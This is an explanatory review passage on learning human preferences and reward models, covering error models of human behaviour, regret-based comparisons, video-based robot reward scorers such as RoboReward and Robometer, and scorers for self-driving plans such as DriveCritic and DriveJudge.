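The claim about realistic descriptions is a conjecture, because nobody has managed to write one down. The complexity of a pair also depends somewhat on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the correct pair the shortest. The argument about minus signs is more secure, because it holds in any language where reversing a sign is easy.

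### Unlimited data still leaves the mistakes

Christiano, who led the work on learning from comparisons of short clips, reaches a related conclusion informally. He supposes we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every difficulty of collecting data and learning from it, and he considers it far from solved.

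With such a table, a program could predict exactly how often the driver takes each route, but that would only let it copy the driver. To do better, it has to decide which trips on B were lapses and which had a good reason, and the table doesn't label them. This requires a model of the driver's errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair" in learning preferences.

Researchers usually improve a machine-learning model by making its predictions more accurate. Once the predictions are perfect, this approach doesn't help them decide which parts of human behaviour to keep. Christiano also doubts that a model of human error would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, because people aren't rational agents with some noise added.

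He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. That example fits the earlier results for taxi drivers and map users. He expects the approach to fail for designing a city or running a company. The argument matters much less if the aim is only to match a skilled person, since a program can then copy that person's mistakes and still succeed.

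### Adding assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong think inferring preferences may still be possible, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set to build into programs.

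One such assumption might be that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, which excludes the anti-rational driver. Another might be that people would behave differently if they wanted something else, which excludes the indifferent driver. Boltzmann rationality implies both whenever β is above zero, so the methods in earlier sections never produce these absurd answers. But it also implies that Alice's delays are random, so it is a stronger assumption than necessary.

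The most natural remedy in the bridge example is to ask the driver. This would probably work, but it adds the assumption that people describe their own reasons accurately. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which merely reordering the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

### Learning biases from data

Another response is to learn how people err instead of specifying it in advance. The program that allowed Alice to discount hyperbolically did this on a small scale by estimating her discounting and her reward together. This was possible because it included only two kinds of planner. If it had allowed every kind, including one that always waits until the last day whatever the reward, it could have inferred nothing from her behaviour about how much she cared.

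Mindermann and Armstrong describe a more flexible method that starts with a planner close to Boltzmann rationality and adjusts it to fit what people do. The initial planner acts as a normative assumption because the method looks for explanations near it. They call the method a promising first attempt.

A program could also learn the planner from cases where it already knows the reward. If a company pays couriers only for speed, the program can treat any departure from the fastest route as a mistake. It could then correct for the same mistakes when it infers what couriers want on their own trips. This seems more reliable than estimating the reward and the planner together, but it assumes that people err in the same way in both settings. It also requires an independent way to know what the couriers want. If a courier took a slower road for the view, the program would mistake that preference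 for a bias.

### People who are still learning

Some behavior that looks irrational comes from inexperience. A person controlling an unfamiliar robot gets better with practice, but most methods assume the person's policy is fixed and treat the early attempts as evidence of what the person wants.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, find that people who are still learning can reveal more about their preferences than experienced people. In their simplest example, someone chooses between button A, which gives an apple, and button B, which gives a banana, but the outcomes are sometimes swapped. An experienced person who likes apples tends to press A. If the outcomes are swapped half the time, the buttons are equivalent and this person's choices reveal nothing. A beginner who presses A and gets an apple will lean towards A next time if they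 like apples and towards B if they don't, so their next choice is evidence of their preference even when the buttons are equivalent. When the buttons are reliable, the experienced person's choices reveal more.

Watching someone learn can even resolve some of the ambiguity caused by shaping. In a small simulated environment, Giles and Chan created four rewards that led to identical behaviour in an experienced person. A simulated learner's behaviour still revealed the true reward, because the learner reacted to each reward as it came in, before it had worked out the long-term consequences.

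These benefits require a program that accounts for learning. Giles and Chan tested this on a simulated 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice, with 25 possible rewards. When the program treated a learner as experienced, or vice versa, it gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4% expected from guessing, even after 181 demonstrations. The early demonstrations caused the most trouble, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. A program that accounted for learning usually did well even if it had the details of the learning process wrong. All the learners were simple algorithms, though, so the tests don't show how closely a program would have to model a real person's learning.

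*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what a program can be guaranteed to infer about a learner's preferences. It considers, among others, no-regret learners, whose average shortfall from the best fixed behaviour shrinks towards zero over time. In the simplest case, with only one state, the program can assume that the learner's last action is best. Acting on this assumption at every step leads to a total loss at most slightly larger than the learner's own, because the program repeats each of the learner's actions one step later.

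But no program can reliably infer from a no-regret learner's choices how good the other options are. If a newcomer tries each route and settles on A, we can tell that A is best, but not whether B is slightly worse or terrible. The paper proves that, for any method of inference, there is some no-regret learner for whom the error in the estimated rewards does not converge to zero.

The true rewards are easier to infer from a learner who discovers them gradually but stays Boltzmann-rational throughout. Such a person keeps taking worse routes at rates that depend on how bad they are, so a program that knows β and the sum of all the rewards can estimate the rewards by counting choices. Early mistakes matter less as later choices accumulate.

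Both guarantees assume that the person eventually learns. The driver who thinks the bridge is closed may never go back to check. In that case, if B is really the best route for that driver, their behaviour will never become what these results require.

### Comparing clips by regret

Misspecification also affects comparisons. The standard model assumes that a person compares two clips by the sum of the rewards within each one, called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that people judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

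regret = V(start) − [return of the clip + V(end)],

where V is the best return that anyone could achieve from a given state onwards. The person probably prefers the clip with the lower regret.

Suppose two clips each show five minutes of driving. In clip 1, the car follows a straight road away from work, so its partial return is −0.5. The best possible return from the car's position falls from −2.0 at the start of the clip to −2.5 at the end. In clip 2, the car heads towards work and makes one unavoidable hard turn, so its partial return is −0.7. The best possible return rises from −2.2 to −1.5.

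| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Chance of preferring it, judged by partial return | Chance of preferring it, judged by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: away from work | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 2: towards work | −0.7 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

Most people would surely say that clip 2 shows better driving, but the partial-return model ranks clip 1 higher because it doesn't account for where the car ends up.

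Knox and colleagues tested this by teaching participants a simple delivery game, including how it awarded points, and then asking them to compare short clips of it. Regret predicted their answers better than partial return did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to behaviour that scored better in the game. The proposal also fits an earlier result from the racing game Enduro, where people gave the program credit for progress towards overtaking a car, even though it had not yet scored.

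Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would identify a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one, while comparisons based on partial return can fail to do so in several settings. Using regret takes more computation, because a program must first work out the best possible behaviour for each reward it considers.

If people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return, it learns a distorted reward. For a step from state s to state s′, it learns the true reward plus V(s′) − V(s). The added term is a form of reward shaping, so it doesn't change the best route as long as the roads stay the same. But if the model scores each step from the current state and action alone, it can fail after a diversion, like the program that kept turning left after the roadworks.

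The regret model also makes a strong assumption, that people know what the best behaviour would have been. They probably have a good idea of this in a small game whose rules they have just learned. Someone judging a robot or a drive through an unfamiliar city may not. For example, a person who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed would mark down a good drive for heading towards it.

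## Do learned preference models work in scenes they were not trained on?

A program that has learned a driver's penalties for travel time and hard turns can plan a route in a new city immediately, because it can measure both on any map. It couldn't do this if it had instead learned a separate score for each road segment, because it would have no scores for the new city's segments.

Distribution shift is a difference between the trajectories a model was trained on and those it has to evaluate. A preference transfers only if the person still cares about the same features to the same degree and the program can measure those features in the new scene. The layout, objects, camera viewpoint and even the robot can vary. If the new scene contains something that matters to the person but isn't among the features, such as the ambulance bay, the model won't account for it.

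### Preferences about kinds of object

How people want a robot to carry an object often depends on the object and what is nearby. A knife should stay away from people, a carton of eggs should stay close to the table, and a bowl of water shouldn't pass over a laptop. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) taught such preferences to a PR2 robot doing household chores and a Baxter robot at a grocery checkout.

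Their program describes each object by properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. A laptop is fragile and electronic, while a glass table is only fragile. For every pair of properties, one for the carried object and one for an object near its path, the program learns weights for four features: the distance between the objects along each of three axes, and whether the nearby object is directly below. Six properties make 36 pairs and therefore 144 weights. Another 75 features describe the arm's position, how the carried object tilts and shakes, and how far it is from surfaces and the goal.

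Nobody has to demonstrate a perfect motion. The robot proposes a trajectory and the person improves it a little, either by choosing a better one from a ranked list or by moving a single point on the path. The program then changes its weights to

w + φ(improved trajectory) − φ(proposed trajectory),

where φ lists a trajectory's features. The maximum-entropy gradient has a similar form, with demonstrated feature counts minus expected ones.

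Suppose all the weights start at zero, and the robot plans a path that carries a bowl of water over a laptop at three points. The person picks a path that avoids the laptop. If we ignore the distance features, the weight for carrying liquids above electronics falls to −3. The robot will now try to avoid carrying coffee over a phone, even if it has never handled either.

But the laptop is also fragile, so the weight for liquid above fragile falls to −3 too. The robot will now avoid carrying water over a glass table, which the person may not mind. The robot needs another correction, at the glass table, to separate the two explanations. A pair of properties that never comes up in training keeps a weight of zero, so the robot treats it as unimportant.

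The robot learns faster from better corrections. If each correction closes, on average, at least a fraction α of the gap in score between the robot's proposal and the best trajectory, Jain and colleagues prove that the average gap over T rounds is at most

2C‖w*‖ / (α√T),

where w* is the person's true weights and C is the greatest possible length of a feature vector. Four times as many corrections halve this bound. Corrections that close a tenth of the gap make it five times as large as corrections that close half. If some corrections fall short of the assumed fraction, the bound gains an extra term for the shortfall. The proof also assumes that the person's true score is a weighted sum of the program's features.

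### Testing new objects and environments

The researchers trained the program on some tasks and tested it on others with a different object, environment or both. For example, a cup might replace a bowl, or the robot might start from another place. The tests covered 35 household tasks and 16 checkout tasks, with expert ratings of 3,400 trajectories as the standard.

In all three cases, the trained program ranked trajectories better at first than an untrained one. Ranking was harder when both the object and the environment changed than when only one did. After enough corrections on the new task, the two programs did equally well, so the earlier training only reduced the number of corrections people had to make.

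Even without earlier training, the program learned quickly. Over 20 rounds of correction, the expert rating of its top choice averaged 89% of the highest available rating at the checkout and 85% in the household. Hand-coded preferences reached 57% and 44%. A method that treated every correction as a perfect demonstration reached 45% and 54%, because it accumulated contradictory examples.

A robot that serves several people also needs preferences that transfer between them. Five students trained a Baxter robot, taking an average of 5.5 minutes per task, and rated the resulting trajectories from 1 to 5. On average, a student's mean rating of the others' trajectories differed by 0.6 points from the rating they gave their own. Two of the five rated the others' trajectories higher than their own, so these differences don't all reflect a preference for one's own training.

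In these experiments, the program received the properties of every object. A robot in a real kitchen would first have to recognise that an unfamiliar ornament is fragile, and the tests did not measure how often it would get this wrong.

### Scoring a video of the task

Vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of images and text, might remove the need to list properties by hand. Many can also process video, so given a video of a robot and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out", they can score how well the robot did. But nobody knows exactly which features the score depends on, so only testing can show whether it is accurate in new scenes.

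*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 of these models on 2,831 videos of real robots. The models scored each attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (a perfect result). The researchers chose a five-point scale because simulated robots learned more slowly from a model that predicted only success or failure.

They also trained two models of their own, RoboReward 4B and 8B, on about 45,000 examples. The names refer to the models' size, 4 or 8 billion parameters, and both started from versions of Qwen3-VL, a publicly available model. The error in this table is the average distance between the model's score and the correct one:

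| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before RoboReward training | 0.892 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before RoboReward training | 1.032 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 |

If all five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models had larger errors. The comparison includes only models released by the end of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

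GPT-5 mini may have placed second partly because the researchers used it to help create and check many of the labels, and the people who verified the test set saw its reasoning. On the 1,000 test videos from RoboArena, where people had scored real attempts, its error was 0.862, slightly higher than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B's.

The averages also hide large differences between the collections of videos. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks but 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel. On another set of household tasks, its error was 1.200, while GPT-5's was 0.283. RoboReward had fewer than 170 training examples from each of the two collections where it did worst, but it had equally few from two others where its error was below 0.5, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain its poor results.

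This benchmark tests new tasks more than new scenes. None of the test instructions appeared in training, but every collection that supplied test videos also supplied training videos. Models trained on RoboReward data were therefore often tested on the same kind of robot they were trained on, and sometimes probably in the same room and from the same camera angle.

### Why negative examples matter

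A negative example is one with a low score, such as a failed attempt. Most robot datasets contain few of them because researchers collected the data to teach robots by imitation. Lee and colleagues therefore made negative examples from successful videos in two ways.

The first method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if the instruction was to do that, partial progress if it was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot. Language models write the new instructions and check the scores. The second method keeps the instruction and cuts the video off before the robot finishes the task.

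The researchers measured the effect by training the 4B model on different mixtures of data:

| Training of the 4B model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| No RoboReward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| No added negative examples | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| Changed instructions only | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Without the added negatives, training made the model worse on the full benchmark, probably because every training video outside RoboArena had a score of 5. A model can fit that data by giving a 5 to any video that doesn't look like RoboArena, regardless of what the robot did.

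The two methods block different shortcuts. The model can't predict the score from the video alone when the same video appears with several instructions and several scores, and it can't predict the score from the instruction alone when the same instruction appears with both complete and shortened videos. It has to compare the video with the instruction, as it must also do in a new scene.

However, many of the test examples were made the same way as the artificial failures added to the training data, so some of the improvement from 1.450 to 0.845 may come from learning what artificial failures look like. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, the added examples made almost no difference, but the model already had thousands of training examples from the same kind of robot. The ablation therefore doesn't show how much artificial failures help with real failures on an unfamiliar robot.

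### Training a robot with the scores

Lee and colleagues also used the scores as rewards for a real robot arm. The robot started with a policy trained on demonstrations and then practised two tasks that were not in RoboReward's training data. They measured its success rate over 20 attempts at each task:

| Source of rewards | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
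| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

On the monkey task, the difference between 10 successes with RoboReward and 15 with a person could be due to chance. The difference between 10 with RoboReward and 2 with Gemini is more convincing. The arm was a WidowX, a type that appears in thousands of RoboReward's training examples, so this was not a test on an unfamiliar robot.

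Some of Gemini's errors were basic. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed closed, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot opened it. It also gave full marks when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. When the researchers asked Gemini to describe the failed drawer attempt, it identified the objects correctly but reported that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled, apparently filling in what usually happens next.

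In the researchers' simulations, more accurate reward models led to better policies, but accuracy on recorded attempts does not guarantee that a robot will behave well when it optimises the score.

### Comparing two attempts

Failed attempts are hard to score. If a robot picks up a marker, carries it most of the way to a pen holder and drops it, its progress could reasonably be scored as 80% or zero. It's much easier to say that a successful attempt was better. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to train on failures that have no scores.

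Robometer is also based on Qwen3-VL 4B. During training it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames. A marker follows each frame of the first video, and one more follows the end of the second. At each marker in the first video, the network can use only the frames up to that point, and small additional networks estimate how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. At the final marker, the network can use both videos and predicts which attempt was better.

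The training loss is the sum of three parts:

L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success.

The preference loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the better attempt. For the progress loss, frame t of a successful video with T frames has a target of t/T, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. The model assigns probabilities to ten levels of progress, and the loss is lower when more of the probability is on the levels nearest the target. The success loss trains the model to distinguish frames that show the completed task from earlier ones. For most failed attempts only the preference loss applies, so nobody has to decide how much progress the robot made before dropping the marker.

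Even successful videos need some correction, because operators often keep recording after the task is finished. The researchers watched ten videos from each source and estimated when the task was usually complete. If a source's endings were very irregular, they did not use it for progress labels but could still use it for comparisons.

Robometer's preference loss lets the model use both videos when choosing between them, whereas the Bradley–Terry method scores each trajectory separately and then compares the scores. Switching to Bradley–Terry made Robometer much worse at ranking attempts in new scenes.

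The training data contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The program makes three kinds of comparison from this data. It pairs a better attempt at a task with a worse one, or a video of the right task with a video of a different task. It also plays part of a successful video backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work.

### Robometer in unfamiliar scenes

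Liang and colleagues recorded new test videos at three universities, using five kinds of robot and human hands. They report 976 trajectories in total, but their breakdown by robot adds up to 571. None of the scenes appeared in the training data of any model they tested, and Robometer's training data also lacked three of the six types of robot or hand.

The most useful measure in these tests is the rank correlation between the models' final scores and the true quality of the attempts. It is the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so random guessing gives about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers trained three versions of Robometer to see which parts of the method mattered:

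| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Rank correlation between attempts | Average score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The paper's text gives the last rank correlation as 0.66. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.64 means the model orders 82% of pairs correctly, compared with about 66% for the version trained only on progress labels.

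The first column hardly changes, because a model could get a perfect correlation on successful videos just by raising its score steadily over time, without tracking the task. Playing videos backwards tests for this, because the score should then fall. Removing reversed videos from training reduced the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, a larger drop than removing the comparisons with unsuccessful attempts or with other tasks.

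These tests also evaluated RoboReward independently. In the new scenes, its 4B model had a rank correlation of 0.50 and its 8B model 0.47, even though the 8B model had a clearly lower error on RoboReward's own benchmark, which uses familiar collections. Both models give only five possible scores, and the resulting ties lower the rank correlation, so the test may slightly understate how well they distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

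Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data instead of its own. Its method therefore explains a fairly small part of its lead over RoboReward, and its larger dataset explains more. Robometer's developers ran the comparison, so it is weaker evidence for Robometer than an independent test.

Results also varied between robots. Robometer's rank correlation was 0.48 on a pair of Koch arms but 0.87 on the SO-101, a small arm missing from its training data, so an unfamiliar robot is not always a problem.

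Training on data from the new setting can still help a great deal. On RoboFAC, a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, Robometer's rank correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after extra training on examples from the collection. Qwen3-VL, given the same extra training but not Robometer's earlier training, reached only 0.10.

### Using Robometer on robots

In one experiment, a robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. At first it succeeded on 20% of attempts. After about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded on 85%, compared with 55% after practice with RoboReward 4B's. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

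RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The same score decided when an attempt was finished, so these scoring errors rewarded the robot for picking up the wrong object and ended attempts early. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so the exact differences between them are uncertain.

Robometer was also useful without reinforcement learning. On 100 attempts in new scenes, it detected failures more accurately overall than RoboReward 4B, although it did poorly on towel folding. It could also search unlabelled recordings for good examples of a task, and robots trained on its selections succeeded more often than those trained on other methods' selections.

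Its scores depend on the wording of the instruction as well as the scene. When the instruction for a long coffee-making task was brief, the predicted progress stalled or fell even though the robot was still doing the task correctly. An instruction that listed the steps fixed this.

### Finishing a task and doing it well

Most labels in these datasets are based on whether the attempt succeeded. A demonstration gets full marks because the robot finished the task, and a shortened or reversed video gets a lower score because it doesn't end with the task finished. RoboReward scores only the final state, so a robot that swings a knife past someone's face and then puts it in a drawer would get 5 out of 5. Jain and colleagues' program could learn from a few corrections to penalise that trajectory.

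The results mainly show how well the models recognise a completed task in a new scene. The exceptions are a small part of the evidence. People judged the RoboArena attempts, and Robometer's tests include attempts of intermediate quality. One task asks the robot to move a computer mouse while avoiding another object, so the instruction includes a preference about the path.

Robometer's own results suggest that judging how well a task was done is harder than recognizing which task was done. In new scenes, it chose the video that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time when the two videos showed different tasks, but it chose the better of two attempts at the same task 82.5% of the time.

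A user can try to state every preference in the instruction, but that only helps if the model can detect whether the robot followed it. Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or how secure a grip is, and its developers did not train it to recognise dangerous states. Its final score for a 28-second attempt uses frames four seconds apart, so the model could miss a knife passing someone's face between frames.

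## How closely do learned scorers match human judgement of driving plans?

The planner in a self-driving car proposes dozens of plans for the next few seconds and carries out the beginning of the highest-scoring one. Many end in roughly the same place, so the scorer has to judge how the car drives as well as where it ends up. Scorers are usually trained on driving logs, which contain only one human trajectory per scene.

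### Learning from the logged trajectory

The simplest approach treats the log as the correct answer. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, train a scorer partly in this way. For each candidate plan, their program calculates the average distance between where the plan puts the car and where the car really was at the same moments. The closest candidate becomes the target, and training minimises

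−log [exp(s*) / Σ exp(s_i)],

where s* is the target's score and the sum runs over all the candidates. This raises the target's score relative to the others.

Suppose a driver travelling at 8 metres per second passes a van parked on the right, with half a metre to spare. One candidate plan follows the same path 0.6 metres further to the right and scrapes the van. Another brakes smoothly and stops behind the van after 15 metres, which is also acceptable. Over five seconds, the scraping plan is on average 0.6 metres from the driver's logged position, and the waiting plan is about 9 metres from it. If no other candidate is closer, the scraping plan becomes the target.

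In a test on 15,202 moments of expert driving, a scorer trained only on closeness to the expert's logged trajectory chose the closest of 133 candidates 9% of the time. Its choices were on average 1.7 metres from the logged trajectory, compared with 5.0 metres for random choices and 0.3 metres for the closest candidates. The scorer had learned something about how experts drive, but the test can't show whether its other choices were bad driving or acceptable alternatives.

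### Scoring alternatives with rules

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, create the missing alternatives. Their program smoothly bends the logged trajectory and changes its speed, then simulates each new version among the recorded traffic. It scores the result with the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), a widely used set of rules:

PDMS = collision × road × (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12.

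Each part is between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Causing a collision or leaving the drivable area can reduce the whole score to 0, so the scraping plan would get 0. The waiting plan would get 0.74 if it covered 15 of a possible 40 metres and did everything else perfectly, so the rules put the two plans in the right order.

The search produced 2.61 million good alternatives across 95,998 scenes. The planner learns to propose these, while the scorer also learns to recognise failed ones. On a standard benchmark, the planner scored 95.1 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for the previous best planner trained on the same data. The benchmark also uses PDMS, and no person judged the alternatives. The result shows that a scorer can learn the rules, but it is evidence about human judgement only to the extent that people agree with those rules.

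### Waymo's rater scores

Waymo, a self-driving car company, has collected human ratings of several trajectories per scene. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 4,021 recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving, such as a flock of birds on the road.

Raters first find the moment when the car has to make an important decision. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 five-second trajectories from that moment, and the program narrows them down to a varied set of usually fewer than 12. The raters pick three of these. At least one must be good driving, while the other two should show different behaviour and may be worse. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses some for each kind of fault:

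| Dimension | Faults | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, near misses and other dangers | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking traffic laws | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Needless, sudden or overcautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitation, needless lane changes, overreaction | 1 |

Raters can deduct extra points when a trajectory has several faults. Taken literally, though, the scale gives 8 to a trajectory whose only fault is being unsafe. This is above 6, the minimum for a trajectory Waymo regards as safe and feasible, and equal to the score for a trajectory with both one needless braking and one needless lane change.

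A new plan gets a rater feedback score based on how close it is to the three rated trajectories. For each one, the program calculates

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0),

where s is the raters' score and d is the plan's distance from that trajectory as a multiple of the allowed distance. At higher speeds, the allowed distance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres forwards or backwards. After five seconds it is 1.8 and 7.2 metres. The program calculates d separately for the two directions and uses the larger value. It then takes the best of the three results at each time, averages the two times and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

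For example, a fast-moving plan might be 1.5 metres to one side of a trajectory rated 10. After three seconds d is 1.5, so the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. After five seconds the plan is within the allowed distance and scores 10, so its final score is 6.6.

This method is fairer to the plan that waits behind the van. If the raters gave 10 to a trajectory that passes the van and 9 to one that waits, the waiting plan gets 9. But the scraping plan gets 10, because it is 0.6 metres from the passing trajectory and the allowed distance at that speed is 0.84 metres after three seconds. A good plan can get 4 if it is unlike all three rated trajectories. The raters judged only the trajectories they saw, and the formula extends their scores to new plans without checking what is around the car.

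### Does distance to the log predict the rater score?

Xu, Lin and colleagues compared distance from the log with rater feedback score for 19 driving models on the dataset's public leaderboard. Models that stayed closer to the log tended to have better rater feedback scores, but the relationship was weak. WayNet was on average 2.8 metres from the log, among the best results, but its rater feedback score was lower than most. HMVLM was further from the log than many others but had one of the highest rater feedback scores, at 7.74.

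The comparison probably overstates how well distance to the log reflects human judgement. Both measures give higher scores to plans closer to fixed trajectories, so some agreement is built in. The comparison also uses each model's average scores, which could agree even if the two measures often ranked plans differently within a scene.

The choice of measure may matter more when developers train on it. Poutine used the rater feedback score as its reward in reinforcement learning and scored 7.99, while AutoVLA used distance to the log and scored 7.56. The models also had different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

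### Fine-tuning on preferences

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a planner on preferences between its own plans. The planner, trained to imitate logged driving, proposed 12 plans per scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, received camera images and a top-down view of the plans, answered a series of questions about the scene and picked one plan. Each choice gave 11 pairs, with the chosen plan preferred to each of the others.

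The fine-tuning method, direct preference optimisation, doesn't need a separate reward model. For each pair, it minimises

−log σ(β · log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β · log(π(l) / π₀(l))),

where w is the preferred plan, l is the other plan, π is the planner's probability of producing a plan and π₀ is its probability before fine-tuning. Since σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), this is the usual loss for pairwise comparisons, with the change in a plan's log-probability in place of its return. If β = 1 and fine-tuning doubles the probability of w while halving that of l, the predicted chance that w is preferred rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

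The researchers tested several kinds of fine-tuning on Waymo's dataset. They measured distance from the trajectory that raters liked best:

| Fine-tuning | Rater feedback score | Average distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.20 |
| Gemini's preferences only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitating the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation, then the raters' preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation, then Gemini's preferences | 8.16 | 2.88 |

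The full method raised the rater feedback score by 0.87, but imitating the raters' favourite trajectory accounts for 0.55 of that. Gemini's preferences alone helped much less and moved the plans further from the raters' favourite.

Fine-tuning on Gemini's preferences led to a higher score than fine-tuning on the raters' own, but this doesn't mean Gemini judges driving better. Gemini compared 12 plans in each scene, while the raters scored only three trajectories. Before any fine-tuning, the plans Gemini picked had an average rater feedback score of 7.30, hardly better than the 7.23 for the planner's most likely plans. Gemini's preference pairs may have helped mainly because there were more of them and they came from the planner's own plans.

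### Choosing between two plans

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests scorers more directly by asking which of two trajectories a person would prefer. It focuses on situations where people are likely to disagree with the rules of EPDMS, an extended version of PDMS that also covers lane keeping, driving direction and traffic lights. Trained human drivers averaged only 0.90 out of 1 on EPDMS, losing points mainly for progress and lane keeping. For example, a driver who moves out of the lane for a few seconds to pass a stopped vehicle fails the lane-keeping rule.

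Each pair contains the logged human drive and an alternative from a fixed library. In 663 of the 1,166 test pairs, one trajectory keeps to its lane better and the other makes more progress. In the remaining 503, the two differ only in progress and the alternative is faster. One of the researchers labelled every test pair, after discarding those that seemed too ambiguous, and preferred the logged drive in 92% of the lane-keeping pairs and 60% of the progress-only pairs.

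EPDMS agreed with these labels 41.4% of the time. It did worse than guessing because the researchers looked for cases where the rules go wrong, so this figure doesn't estimate its accuracy in ordinary driving. GPT-5 agreed 55.2% of the time without special training. DriveCritic, a smaller vision-language model that the researchers trained for the task, agreed 76.0% of the time, but it changed its answer in 18% of pairs when they swapped the order of the trajectories.

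Always choosing the logged drive would have been right in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78%. That rule can't compare two new plans, and DriveCritic's input didn't identify which trajectory came from the log. But with this imbalance, a model could score well by picking the trajectory that looks more like a human's, without capturing why a person would prefer it.

The training labels make this more likely. For the lane-keeping pairs, Song and colleagues assumed that the logged drive was better. GPT-5 labelled the progress-only pairs using instructions based on the annotator's guidelines, and with those instructions it agreed with the verified test labels 82% of the time. The test measured DriveCritic's agreement with one person, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure whether other people would agree with that person.

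### Letting a model choose the rules

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines a vision-language model, a type of model that is often imprecise about distances, with fixed rules, which measure distances well but ignore context. The model selects which of seven rules are relevant to a scene, and ordinary software calculates the score from those rules. In one example, the car crosses into the opposite lane to get around a construction zone. EPDMS penalises this heavily, but DriveJudge ignores the rules that don't fit the situation and gives it a perfect score.

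DriveJudge's training labels came from people who watched human driving that had scored badly on the rules and judged whether it was reasonable in context. This produced labels for 33,577 two-second clips, 15.3% of them unreasonable. When people called a clip reasonable despite its low score on a rule, the researchers treated that rule as irrelevant in that scene. In a test on 1,083 clips, DriveJudge scored a randomly chosen reasonable clip higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS and 50% for guessing. Because the labels came from people, this is better evidence of agreement with human judgement than a test on labels from a language model would be.

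The researchers also trained and tested DriveJudge on DriveCritic's pairs. They first removed 304 test pairs that they considered ambiguous, which changed what the test measures:

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,166 pairs | Accuracy on the remaining 862 |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the logged drive | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
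| DriveJudge | not tested | 82.8% |

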